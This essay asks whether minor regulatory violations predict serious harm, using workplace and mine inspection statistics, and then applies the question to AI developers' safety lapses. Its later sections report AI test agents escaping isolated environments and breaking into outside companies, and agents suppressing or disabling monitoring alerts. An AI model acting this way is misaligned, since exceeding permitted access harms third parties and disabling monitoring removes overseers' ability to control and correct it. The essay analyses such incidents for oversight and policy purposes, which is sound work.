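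He proposed looking at whether firms break other agencies' rules. His team matched OSHA's inspections in 2008 and 2009 with EPA's records. The more often a site had been out of compliance with pollution law, the larger its OSHA fines tended to be. At sites that were in violation most or all of the time, OSHA's fines were more than five times as large as at sites EPA had never inspected.

This is useful evidence that violations reflect something lasting about a firm, because one inspector's thoroughness can't explain why two agencies' findings match. However, the factor of five comes from comparing very different workplaces. EPA inspects refineries and chemical works far more than shops and offices, and those plants have more for OSHA to find. It is more informative to compare sites that EPA inspected and found compliant with sites it found in violation, though plant size could explain some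 of that gap too.

Finkel's team planned to test whether its warning signs would have identified workplaces that later had fatal accidents, which would be a better test than fines.

Johnson and colleagues took several precautions against under-reporting. They left out sites that OSHA had listed only because it doubted their figures. When they also excluded every site with a recordkeeping citation, the estimated effect of assignment rose slightly, from 3.5 to 4 percent. They found no sign that workplaces adjusted their figures to stay just below the cut-offs. OSHA's audits had also found little misreporting, but they compared the survey answers with the employer's own injury log, so an employer that left an injury out of the log could pass. These precautions make the estimated effect of inspections more credible, but they don't fully answer Finkel's complaint about workplaces that never reach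 the list.

### The most dangerous sites or the most responsive ones

A regulator with a perfect ranking of sites by danger might still not know where to send inspectors. Suppose one factory will have 40 injuries next year and an inspection would prevent one of them, while another will have 20 and an inspection would prevent four. Inspecting the second factory would prevent more injuries, even though the first is more dangerous. Weil separated targeting by risk from targeting by effectiveness in the same way for construction in 2004.

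Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by inspecting the sites where an inspection would help most. Inspecting the sites with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. They put the social value of either approach at up to $850 million over the decade. In their Regulatory Review article, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, they say up to 16,000 fewer workers would have been hurt.

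The two approaches probably give similar results because the same percentage reduction prevents more injuries at sites that have more of them. A 9 percent reduction prevents nine injuries at a site that would have had 100, but fewer than one at a site that would have had five. In the data for 2007–2010, assignment to inspection prevented 0.8 to 1.0 injuries a year at the sites with the most predicted injuries, compared with about 0.2 at the average site in the whole study. The results were similar when the analysis used only information that OSHA would have had at the time.

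Part of this gain seems to come from choosing bigger workplaces. OSHA ranked sites by injury rate, so a plant with 10 injuries among 50 workers came ahead of one with 100 injuries among 1,000, even though the larger plant had more injuries to prevent. Choosing bigger workplaces makes sense if the aim is to reduce total injuries, but it would do little for small ones, which have the highest death rates and which the scheme mostly left out already. Johnson and colleagues also acknowledge that firms may find it unfair if a model chooses them for reasons nobody can explain. An agency that must show it uses neutral criteria would have to take that objection seriously.

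A long violation record may be most useful for showing how a firm responds to inspections. If inspectors have found the same hazard on seven visits to a roofer, they have good reason to expect it on the eighth. They have little reason to think another ordinary citation will change anything, though a court order or repeated shutdowns might. A plant that fixed everything after its last inspection is probably safer, and an inspector may do more good by visiting one that has never been inspected.

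## How much should a record of minor violations raise the expected risk?

A roofer that keeps leaving roof edges unprotected may differ from others in some lasting way, such as having an owner who won't pay for guardrails. Each violation is then a sign of the problem but doesn't make it worse. Alternatively, a violation or its citation may change what happens next. A crew that works without guardrails and comes to no harm may stop using them, while a citation may lead the owner to buy some.

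Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, explains the difference with urns of red and black balls. People draw from their own urns, and a red ball means that the event happens. In one version the urns have different mixtures and people put each ball back, so drawing red tells us about the urn but doesn't change it. In another, everyone starts with the same mixture and gets extra red balls after drawing a red one. In both versions, people who drew red before are more likely to draw it again. (A citation that leads to repairs would take red balls out.)

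Two inspections per site may not be enough to tell whether plants differ in risk from the start or whether the result of one inspection changes the risk at the next. Suppose half of all plants have a 10 percent chance of a violation at every inspection and the other half have a 50 percent chance. After a violation, the chance of another at the next inspection is 43 percent, and after a clean inspection it is 24 percent. Now suppose instead that all plants start with a 30 percent chance, which rises to 43 percent after a violation and falls to 24 percent after a clean inspection. The two cases would produce the same pattern of results over the first two inspections and would differ at the third.

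| First two inspections | Chance of a violation at the third, if plants differ | Chance at the third, if the last result changes the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, clean | 19% | 24% |
| Violation, clean | 39% | 24% |
| Clean, violation | 39% | 43% |
| Violation, violation | 48% | 43% |

If plants differ only in their underlying risk, the order of their inspection results doesn't matter. Researchers therefore need each site's history over time to test whether this is the case. Heckman credits Bates and Neyman with showing this for accidents in 1951, after others had failed to answer the question from accident totals alone.

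The order of violations isn't conclusive evidence that one causes another either, because a site can change for unrelated reasons. A plant may have a careless manager for three years and then a good one. Recent violations would then predict better than old ones, as Fan and colleagues found for manufacturers. Random assignment, as in the study by Johnson and colleagues, is a cleaner way to test the effect of an inspection.

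Without random assignment, researchers can estimate an equation like this:

violation now = site's own baseline + δ × (number of past violations) + chance

Here δ is the effect of each past violation. If researchers assume every site has the same baseline risk, their estimate of δ includes the lasting differences between sites and is too high. In Heckman's data on married women's employment, methods that handled these differences badly greatly overstated the effect of past work. Citations prompt repairs, so the true δ for inspections could be negative even when the estimate is positive. Mines have enough inspections for researchers to estimate a baseline for each one, but most workplaces under OSHA have too few.

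### From a record to an expected rate

Road-safety researchers have a similar problem because most junctions and rail crossings have too few accidents to judge them on their own records. A standard solution, called *empirical Bayes*, combines a site's record with the average for similar sites. *Empirical Bayes Approach to the Estimation of "Unsafety"* (Hauer, 1990), a report for the US Federal Highway Administration, gives the example of a rail crossing that had two accidents in five years, when similar crossings averaged 0.12. The method estimates the crossing's true rate at 0.48 accidents per five years, which is four times the average but about a quarter of what the record alone suggests.

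The same method works for citations. Assume that the number at each inspection varies by chance around the site's own rate, following a Poisson distribution. Assume also that these rates follow a gamma distribution across sites, a flexible curve for quantities that can't be negative. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its average is a/b. A site with *x* citations in *t* inspections then has

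expected rate = (a + x) / (b + t)

This is the same as a weighted average:

expected rate = [b / (b + t)] × group average + [t / (b + t)] × site's observed rate

In effect, every site starts with *a* imaginary citations from *b* imaginary inspections, and these matter less as real inspections accumulate.

In an invented group with a = 2 and b = 1, the average site has two citations per inspection. A site with eight citations in two inspections has an observed rate of 4, but its expected rate is (2 + 8) / (1 + 2), or about 3.3. The table shows how the estimate changes with more inspections.

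| Inspections | Expected rate after 4 citations at each | Expected rate after no citations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 0.05 |

The estimated rate for an uninspected site is the group average, which is twice the rate for a site with one clean inspection. OSHA gives both the same discount for having no serious history.

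The table also shows that sites with four citations at their first inspection should average three at their second, even if nobody repairs anything. Chance can explain this part of the drop between inspections, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. *Estimating Safety by the Empirical Bayes Method*, by Hauer, Harwood and colleagues, describes the method's two purposes as correcting for regression to the mean and getting more precise estimates than two or three years of accident data can give.

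A site's record should change the estimate more when underlying citation rates vary more between sites. If a = 20 and b = 10, the average is still two citations per inspection, but most sites have rates close to it. Eight citations in two inspections would then raise the expected rate only to 2.3. If all sites had the same underlying rate, a site's record would not change the estimate at all.

Researchers can estimate these differences from the counts. In Hauer's data on urban rail crossings with little traffic, 9,770 crossings had no accidents in 1980, 160 had one and 9 had more. The mean was 0.0181 accidents per crossing and the variance was 0.0199. If all the crossings had been equally dangerous, the variance would have roughly equaled the mean, so the excess of 0.0018 reflects real differences between them. These figures imply that *a* is about 0.18 and *b* about 10 years. A single accident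 in a year therefore raises a crossing's expected rate about sixfold, from one accident every 55 years to one every nine.

The choice of comparison group also matters, and Hauer admits that making it takes judgement. Drivers in Ontario averaged 0.061 accidents in 1984, but 22-year-olds averaged 0.084 and 22-year-old men 0.115. Knowing that a driver is a 22-year-old man therefore nearly doubles the starting estimate, before considering his record. Similarly, ten citations may be a lot for a warehouse but normal for an iron foundry.

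### From minor citations to serious ones

So far, the formula only predicts more violations of the kind it counts. To get from minor violations to serious ones, we also need to know how closely the two rates move together across sites. Suppose that each 1 percent increase in a site's minor rate above average goes with an increase of *s* percent in its serious rate:

serious risk relative to average = 1 + s × (expected minor rate / average minor rate − 1)

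The hypothetical site with eight minor citations has an expected minor citation rate 67 percent above average. Its risk of a serious violation depends on s, the share of that excess that carries over. If s = 1, the risk is also 67 percent above average. If s = 0.25, it is 17 percent above average, and if s = 0, the minor citations don't raise it.

None of the workplace studies estimates *s* for minor violations. The closest figure is the roughly fourfold difference between ordinary violators and compliant plants in EPA's records, described earlier, but it is too crude to use as an estimate of *s*. The value of *s* could also be different for deaths, because many minor violations involve hazards that rarely kill anyone.

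### Why a real warning is usually a false alarm

A record can be strongly associated with a rare event and still be a poor way to forecast it. In the last quarter of 2010, 18 of the 1,560 coal mines (about 1.2 percent) in the data used by Morantz and colleagues had a death. If a bad record tripled this risk to about 3.5 percent, more than 96 percent of the mines with bad records would still have no death that quarter.

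Now suppose that 260 mines, one in six, have such a record. The invented results below keep the real totals.

| | Death | No death | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a bad record | 9 | 251 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 1,291 | 1,300 |
| Total | 18 | 1,542 | 1,560 |

The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged mines that go on to have a death:

positive predictive value = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms) = 9 / 260 = 3.5%

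The flagged mines are five times as dangerous as the others, but only one in 29 of them has a death. A bad record would have to mean 43 times the average risk for half of the flagged mines to have one.

The real base rate may be even lower. Poplin and colleagues' counts imply that about 1.2 percent of coal mines had a death in a year, although they cover an earlier period and only bituminous coal. If the quarterly risk is a quarter of that, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

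A longer forecast makes a warning more useful. If the average mine has a 1.2 percent chance of a death each year and a bad record triples that risk for a decade, a mine with a bad record has about a 30 percent chance of at least one year with a death, compared with 11 percent for an average mine. But few mines keep the same managers, equipment and working conditions for that long.

### Ranking sites and forecasting for one site

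For a regulator choosing where to send inspectors, the invented record would be very useful. The 260 flagged mines include nine of the 18 that will have a death, while 260 mines chosen at random would include about three. MSHA made 477 special inspections of worrying mines between April 2010 and September 2012, and Morantz and colleagues infer that the agency could target at least 200 mines a year. If it inspects a flagged mine and finds little wrong, it wastes some time but does little harm.

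The same record would be a poor basis for predicting that a particular mine will soon have a death. Anyone who predicted a death at each of the 260 mines would be wrong 251 times. Closing a mine or prosecuting its managers would require much better evidence, such as a direct finding that the mine is full of explosive dust.

Even a very bad record doesn't prove that a site is among the worst. Hauer describes a junction in Toronto that had five accidents of one type during morning rush hours in three years, about 20 times the 0.24 expected at an average junction with the same traffic. He estimates its true rate at 0.93 per three years and the chance that it belongs to the most dangerous 5 percent of such junctions at 77 percent. His figures also imply about a 40 percent chance of no such accident there in another three years if nothing changes.

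Even imperfect information can make inspections much more effective. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate at a group of plants, with the extra visits assigned at random. Compliance rose only slightly. They then used simulations from a model to estimate that the inspections the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would, even though the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted. This estimate depends on the model.

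### Allowing for inspection effort

Regulators that choose which plants to inspect create very uneven records. In India, Duflo and colleagues found that half of the plants were inspected less than once a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might be inspected ten times. If inspectors find one violation per visit at two equally clean plants, a plant visited ten times will have ten times as many violations on file as a plant visited once.

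Visits vary in length, so counting them isn't always enough. In the invented group with a = 2 and b = 1, *t* can instead measure inspection time in units of one standard eight-hour inspection. Two plants each have eight citations from two visits. At the first, each visit lasted four hours, so t = 1 and the expected rate is 10 / 2 = 5 citations per standard inspection, which is 2.5 times the group average. At the second, each visit lasted 16 hours, so t = 4 and the expected rate is 10 / 5 = 2, the same as the group average.

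MSHA makes a similar correction when it sets fines. MSHA's *Special Assessment General Procedures* scores both a mine operator's overall history and its repeat violations of the same standard by the number of violations per inspection day over the previous 15 months. The rule in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, counts only violations that the operator has paid for or that have become final. The score for repeats applies only after an operator has at least 10 violations, which avoids drawing strong conclusions from a few.

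Dividing the number of violations by inspection time assumes that inspectors find violations at a steady pace. If they find the obvious ones in the first few hours, a plant they inspect for a week will have a misleadingly low rate. Dividing by time also doesn't correct for inspectors who have read a site's file and go straight to its known faults. A regulator can check for this by sending inspectors who haven't seen the files to a random sample of sites, for visits of the same length.

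## What does this evidence imply for reading AI developers' minor lapses?

AI developers have no equivalent of MSHA's regular inspections. Outsiders learn about their minor lapses mostly from documents the companies publish, and from journalists and campaigners who compare those documents with the companies' promises. The resulting record is thin and uneven, but some cases are well documented.

### Late reports and missed deadlines

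Many of the promises date from May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Each agreed to publish a *safety framework*, a plan for testing its most capable models for severe dangers and deciding what safeguards they need. According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies also agreed to release details of their risk thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025.

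In February 2025, a watchdog group, The Midas Project (2025), found that most of the sixteen companies had failed to meet some part of the promise. Ten months later, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks. Six of the original sixteen were missing from the list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

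xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version by May 10. It missed that deadline, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reports. In July it released its Grok 4 model without a public safety report, according to Fortune (2025). The fuller framework appeared in August, about three months after xAI's own deadline and six months after the one it had accepted at Seoul.

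Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without a *model card*, the document in which a developer normally describes a model's safety tests. Critics said this broke promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at Seoul, according to Fortune (2025). Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". It had explained the missing card by calling the release "experimental", according to a timeline from the campaign group PauseAI. TIME reports that the card came 22 days after the release and had only a brief section on safety tests. That August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter about the delay (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

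Anthropic disclosed its own lapses. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic (2026) still lists the shortfalls it found on the policy's web page:

- It finished one round of safety evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the test tasks named in the policy without updating the policy, which may or may not have required an update.
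- Some evaluations left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it make several attempts and counting the best one.
- In one domain, the evaluations weren't designed to provide the safety margin in the policy, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. It also extended the deadline for evaluations from three months to six, saying this would prevent rushed, poorer tests. That may well be right, but an employer that misses an OSHA deadline can't double it. Because Anthropic writes its own rule, an evaluation that would have been late in 2024 may not be late now.

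### Test agents that broke into other companies

Two AI developers disclosed much graver incidents in July 2026. OpenAI said that an AI agent had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic said that its Claude models had left their test environments and broken into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

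California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

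Because these break-ins had victims, unlike a late model card, they don't belong in a count of minor lapses. They are more like a chemical plant leak that forces an evacuation but kills nobody, so they could serve as an outcome that minor lapses might predict.

That test would give an odd result now, because the two companies with the best-known break-ins were among the three with the best safety grades. In early July the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, graded the main developers on safety. It gave Anthropic the top grade, a C+, gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and failed xAI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). OpenAI's announcement came two weeks after the grades.

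This doesn't show that good safety practices are useless. The grades cover much more than lapses, and a company that runs more tests on more capable agents has more chances for one to escape. Companies can also disclose only the escapes they notice. Other companies may have had the same problem. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, also mentioned loss-of-control incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations.

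### How well the comparison with plants holds

Records of plants and mines are useful for prediction only under certain conditions. AI developers don't fully meet any of them.

| Condition | Plants and mines | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Many comparable sites | About 13,000 mines, millions of workplaces | Twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025 |
| Regular outside inspection | At least two visits a year to every mine | None yet |
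| Agreed classes of severity | Legal classes, from minor to willful | Legal definitions of the gravest incidents only |
| A known measure of exposure | Hours worked and hours of inspection | No agreed measure |
| Outcomes frequent enough to check | Thousands of work deaths a year | No catastrophes, a few known break-ins |

The small number of developers is the hardest problem to fix. Suppose six of the twelve have bad records, six have good ones, and three eventually have a disaster. Even if all three disasters happened at developers with bad records, the chance of that by luck alone would be 1 in 11. Stronger evidence would require more disasters, which nobody should want. With four, all at developers with bad records, the chance would fall to 1 in 33.

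The twelve companies aren't very similar either. They include Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as well as companies whose whole business is building the most capable models. Researchers could get more data by studying each model release instead of each company, and then test whether a developer that published one report late was more likely to be late with the next. But this would be like inspecting a dozen mines many times each. Researchers would learn a lot about those mines but little about how well a bad record predicts a disaster at mines in general.

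Without regular inspections, public scrutiny works more like OSHA's complaint inspections. A journalist who hears that a model card is missing looks into that, but doesn't check everything else the company promised. Outsiders can easily compare a model's release date with the date of its report, but they usually can't tell whether the tests were thorough or were finished before the release.

There is also no agreed way to grade what they find. Google's critics thought the missing model card broke an international commitment, while Google denied that it was a violation. The companies' own frameworks often don't settle such arguments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

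Developers release models at very different rates, so counts of their lapses need to be adjusted for exposure. A company that is late with two of its ten reports has more lapses than one that is late with its only report, but a lower lapse rate. Escapes might best be counted per hour that agents run in tests, adjusted for how capable the agents are. There is no agreed measure of this kind, and a raw count of incidents has the same fault as a count of mine injuries that ignores the number of miners.

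Catastrophes are too rare to test whether minor lapses predict them. New York's law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No AI incident on that scale has happened. Break-ins and other containment failures might become common enough to study, but that would only show whether lapses predict those failures, not catastrophes.

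### Laws that could create an inspection record

Some of these gaps may narrow over the next few years. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, as well as a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model before deploying it, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers that fail to publish can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. A delay like Google's could therefore now be illegal, if the model is large enough for the law to cover it.

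Developers must also report *critical safety incidents* to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The definition focuses on events such as theft of a model, loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not qualify. OpenAI has asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to bypass other companies' security, according to Engadget.

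SB 53 does not provide for outside inspections. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, originally included third-party audits, but legislators left them out of SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The reports will be exempt from New York's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), so the state could build a useful record that outside researchers can't see. The state opened its registration portal for large developers on November 10, 2026. The attorney general has announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York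 Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois comes closest to creating regular inspections. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, large developers must hire independent auditors every year to check whether they comply with their safety frameworks. The developers must publish redacted summaries and give the full reports to the state, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

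These audits would solve only part of the problem. If the law covers six developers, it will produce 30 audits in five years, while MSHA must carry out at least 26,000 mine inspections every year. Each developer also writes its own framework. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the framework must cover how the developer sets its risk thresholds, among other subjects, but a developer with lax thresholds could still pass an audit that a stricter one fails. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. TechNet has an interest in avoiding audits, but its objection is fair, since two auditors might grade the same lapse differently.

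The European Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. More than 30 of these requests went to companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. They are probably the closest thing so far to a regulator's list of minor AI violations, though a request isn't a finding that a company broke the law. The office can also evaluate a company's model if the company's answers are insufficient.

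According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins and plans to open formal proceedings against both, although the decision could slip to January. It isn't clear how far the EU rules cover models that a company is still testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

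The US government could still change the state laws. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2, 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting duties. In November, one of its sponsors outlined a revision that would keep stronger state laws in force, but she hadn't released the full text, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

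### The case that lapses reveal weak management

People who take minor lapses seriously usually argue that these lapses reflect how a company manages safety in general. A developer that releases a model before finishing its safety report may also be careless about security or testing, and those habits could matter a great deal when a model is dangerous.

The evidence from plants gives this argument some support. Factories with violations in several years had higher accident rates, and in construction, serious violations probably predict deaths. Poor compliance may also carry over from one area of regulation to another, since sites that often broke pollution law tended to receive larger OSHA fines.

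The argument that minor lapses predict serious ones may be stronger for AI developers than for large manufacturers. In mining, the link between violations and injuries was clearest at small coal mines, perhaps because one foreman was responsible for everything. An AI developer may have thousands of employees, but a few executives can decide both when to release its next model and whether the safety report must be ready by then.

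However, an isolated violation was almost no help in predicting later accidents at those factories, and the construction result concerns serious violations, whereas a late document is more like an unsigned injury log. The people who write model cards may also have little to do with the engineers who isolate test environments, just as the people who made refinery workers wear gloves may have had no say over the pipes.

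Missed deadlines are also too common for us to learn much from them. Suppose 90 percent of careless developers and 60 percent of careful ones would miss a deadline for publishing a safety framework. If we thought a developer was equally likely to be careless or careful, a missed deadline should raise our estimate that it is careless only from 50 to 60 percent. These figures are invented, but since most of the Seoul signatories fell short in some way, the real difference could easily be this small.

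### The case that incentives matter more

The opposing argument is that minor lapses may not predict the decisions that matter most, because those will be expensive ones, such as holding back a profitable model while a competitor releases its own. A company that publishes every report on time could still release the model, and one that is careless about paperwork could still hold it back if its executives believed that many people could die.

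Plants do seem to respond to costs in this way. In Blundell and colleagues' model of air pollution, plants put off repairs until penalties made waiting more expensive. In a laboratory test of Harrington's theory, students playing the role of firms complied much more often when they faced frequent inspections and heavy fines. BP reduced injuries at its refineries while pressing them to cut costs. But handrails and gloves were cheap, so buying them revealed little about what BP would do when safety cost more.

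According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and in April it clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. In 2024 Anthropic was careful enough to report an evaluation that was three days late, but nobody could have inferred from this whether the commitment to pause would last.

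The example has limits, because openly changing a policy is different from secretly breaking it. Anthropic has also carried out some demanding parts of the policy. It says it activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025.

Some minor lapses involve the same incentives as serious ones. Google chose to release Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days before publishing its model card, presumably because it saw a disadvantage in waiting. A company that won't wait three weeks for a document may be less likely to wait six months for a safeguard. But Google may have released the model without the card because it believed the model was safe, in which case the late card shows little about what Google would do with a model it considered dangerous.

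xAI's release of its coding model is better evidence of how it would handle an inconvenient safety limit than its missed deadline in May, because the release broke a limit xAI had set for itself. The framework that xAI published in August 2025 barred it from deploying a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, also reports that company documents show a violation. xAI defended the release, and the immediate danger was probably modest.

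So the plant evidence can't settle which argument is right, but it suggests how to combine them. A lapse that could result from disorganisation, such as an evaluation that runs three days late, is mostly evidence about management, while one that saves the company money or time is also evidence about its priorities.

### Why an open company can look worse

Outsiders probably know about Anthropic's four shortfalls only because the company reviewed its own compliance and published the results. A developer that never did such a review would have nothing to publish, so anyone who only counted known lapses would conclude that Anthropic was the less careful of the two.

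Specific promises have a similar effect, so counting violations makes developers with vague commitments look better. Outsiders could see that Grok Code Fast 1 broke xAI's policy because the policy contained a number. If xAI had promised only to consider honesty before each release, nobody could have shown that it broke its word. Developers with no framework can't violate one, although they may be breaking their promise to write one.

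A developer's disclosures can also be used against it in court. California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own October 2026 report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites OpenAI's later research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The state accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, while OpenAI points to the detailed technical and independent reports it has published since the break-in. Whoever is right, other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer.

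Better internal reporting can also increase the number of known lapses. Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting noncompliance in February 2026 and gave employees a way to ask informally about possible violations of its policy. If reported lapses then rise, it could be because staff are more willing to speak up, as may have happened when mines reported more near misses after a death.

The fairest comparison would use only lapses that outsiders can see at every developer, such as a delay between a model's release and its safety report. Google's report for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 22 days late, and xAI had published none for Grok 4 when Fortune reported on it. Self-reported lapses are more useful as a check on honesty. If a developer has had several visible failures but has never reported a minor one, it probably isn't looking for them or isn't publishing what it finds.

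### Which lapses deserve the most weight

Repeated violations were a better warning at factories than isolated ones, so a developer's lapses should count for more when the same safeguard fails again after the company has been told about an earlier failure.

Google may have repeated the lapse of publishing a model card late. Model Republic reports that Google released an updated version of Deep Think, its reasoning system, and relied on the evaluation of an earlier model. Google said its additional safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggests that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, users had access to a new frontier model for seven days before its card appeared, after the earlier complaints about Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the delay was a third as long as the one for Gemini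 2.5 Pro, and the evidence about which model was running is indirect.

How the developer responds to a lapse also matters. A plant cited for an unguarded press has to fit a guard, but an AI developer that skipped a required test can either run the test or change the rule that required it. Both responses make a repeat less likely to appear in the record, but only running the test makes anyone safer, unless the old rule was a bad one.

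A lapse also deserves more weight if the failed safeguard directly protects against catastrophe. At Upper Big Branch, the most important citations were for coal dust and poor ventilation. For an AI developer, comparable safeguards include isolating test environments, monitoring agents, protecting models from theft, and testing whether models are dangerous.

By this standard, Anthropic's three-day delay hardly matters. The weaknesses in its evaluations matter more because the policy requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain capabilities, and the company may not realise that a model has reached them if a test doesn't bring out its full ability. Anthropic considered the risk of substantially underestimating its models low, and it began tracking the gaps in its tests. The weaknesses are therefore a reason to check its later evaluations rather than strong evidence of danger.

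OpenAI's disclosure about monitoring deserves more weight still, even if the agents did no damage. Monitoring is supposed to catch dangerous behavior, and it can't do that if the agent can switch it off. The report came about three months after the break-in at Hugging Face, but its date doesn't show when the problem began. OpenAI deserves credit for finding the problem and publishing it. The most worrying case would be an agent getting past a safeguard through a weakness the developer already knew about and had said it had fixed.

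Rare lapses can also be more revealing than common ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 percent of careless developers would release a model that exceeded their own written safety limit, but only 2 percent of careful ones would. If we initially thought a developer was equally likely to be careless or careful, such a release should raise the probability that it is careless to about 91 percent, compared with 60 percent for the missed deadline. But even if we were certain that a developer was careless, we wouldn't know how likely it was to cause a catastrophe, because nobody has yet measured how much more often careless AI developers cause catastrophes than careful ones.
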